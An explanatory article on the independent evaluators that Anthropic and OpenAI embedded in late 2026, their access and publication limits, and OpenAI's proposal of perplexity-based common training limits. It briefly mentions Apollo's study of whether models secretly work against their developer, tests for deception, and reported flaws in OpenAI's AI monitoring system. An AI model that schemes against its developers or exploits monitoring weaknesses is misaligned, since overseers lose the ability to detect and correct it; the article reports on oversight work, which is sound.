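In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could see whether staff ran the tests they were supposed to run, and what happened when an alert went off. By late November the arrangements were:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
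|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
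| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to its promise. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined secrets, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal. Both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers published, but Anthropic became more flexible late in the negotiations. Its other evaluators still have much weaker rights.

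OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff talk to one another, and that only two seem able to interview employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

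These limits matter most for questions about culture. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager cut a test short to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover the company's practices.

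Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can complain directly to it if the company refuses access. This could be valuable because the directors can stop a release and may learn of a problem without depending on executives to tell them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although the company approves which of its staff may take part and provides the computing power.

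Both developers choose their own evaluators. Goodfire's independence is the least clear, because most of its work helps OpenAI's researchers directly. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. A six-week visit falls well short of that, and staff can behave more carefully than usual while it lasts. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release, and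 no regulator enforces the two companies' promises.

Outside reviewers have changed some technical decisions. OpenAI says it patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in their summer pilot, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. No embedded evaluator's finding is publicly known to have delayed a release yet, but Transluce wasn't due to start until early December.

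### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

A company may agree with an evaluator that a delay would be safer and still not wait if its rivals would carry on. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

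The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both treat this as a coordination problem. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators first, then an industry agreement on the pace of development, and finally cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The order makes sense because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if somebody can check whether the others are keeping it. But as in the race model, each company gains by going faster while its rivals wait.

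On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist made a more specific proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested common limits that no developer would cross until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor AI. One possible condition was a replacement for monitoring models' chains of thought. He based the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its logarithm is

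L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in a text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports the figures OpenAI published for its own models, measured on company code they hadn't trained on. The right-hand column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

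| Stage | L | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve long-standing mathematics problems consistently | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a starting date. He thought the matter was urgent because AI could start making major improvements to its own training methods as early as 2027.

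Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same page of code equally well, and the logarithms add up to −700 for each. If one company's system divides the page into 1,000 tokens, its L is 0.70. If the other's divides it into 1,250, its L is 0.56, so it would seem to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first had only reached. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, so a version of the rule that didn't adjust for this would restrict Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need a common text that none of their models had been trained on.

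The measure also covers only pretraining. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pachocki did say that perplexity should be combined with other measurements.

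Some critics think such calls are self-interested. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. Common limits can protect whichever company is ahead when the limits take effect, and a company worried about the cost of the race might welcome a rule that lets everyone spend less. But a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer. OpenAI's publication of its figures is some evidence of sincerity, since competitors could then see roughly where the company stands.

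Others don't want a slowdown. Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI, though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and may try to pass safety rules, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A law could impose limits that the companies can't easily agree on themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law.

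Altman supports common limits, but no rival has publicly committed to one, and nobody could enforce one yet. Each company would also have to let somebody verify its figures. Embedded evaluators could do this, but none of the four assessments OpenAI has announced includes checking its models' perplexity.
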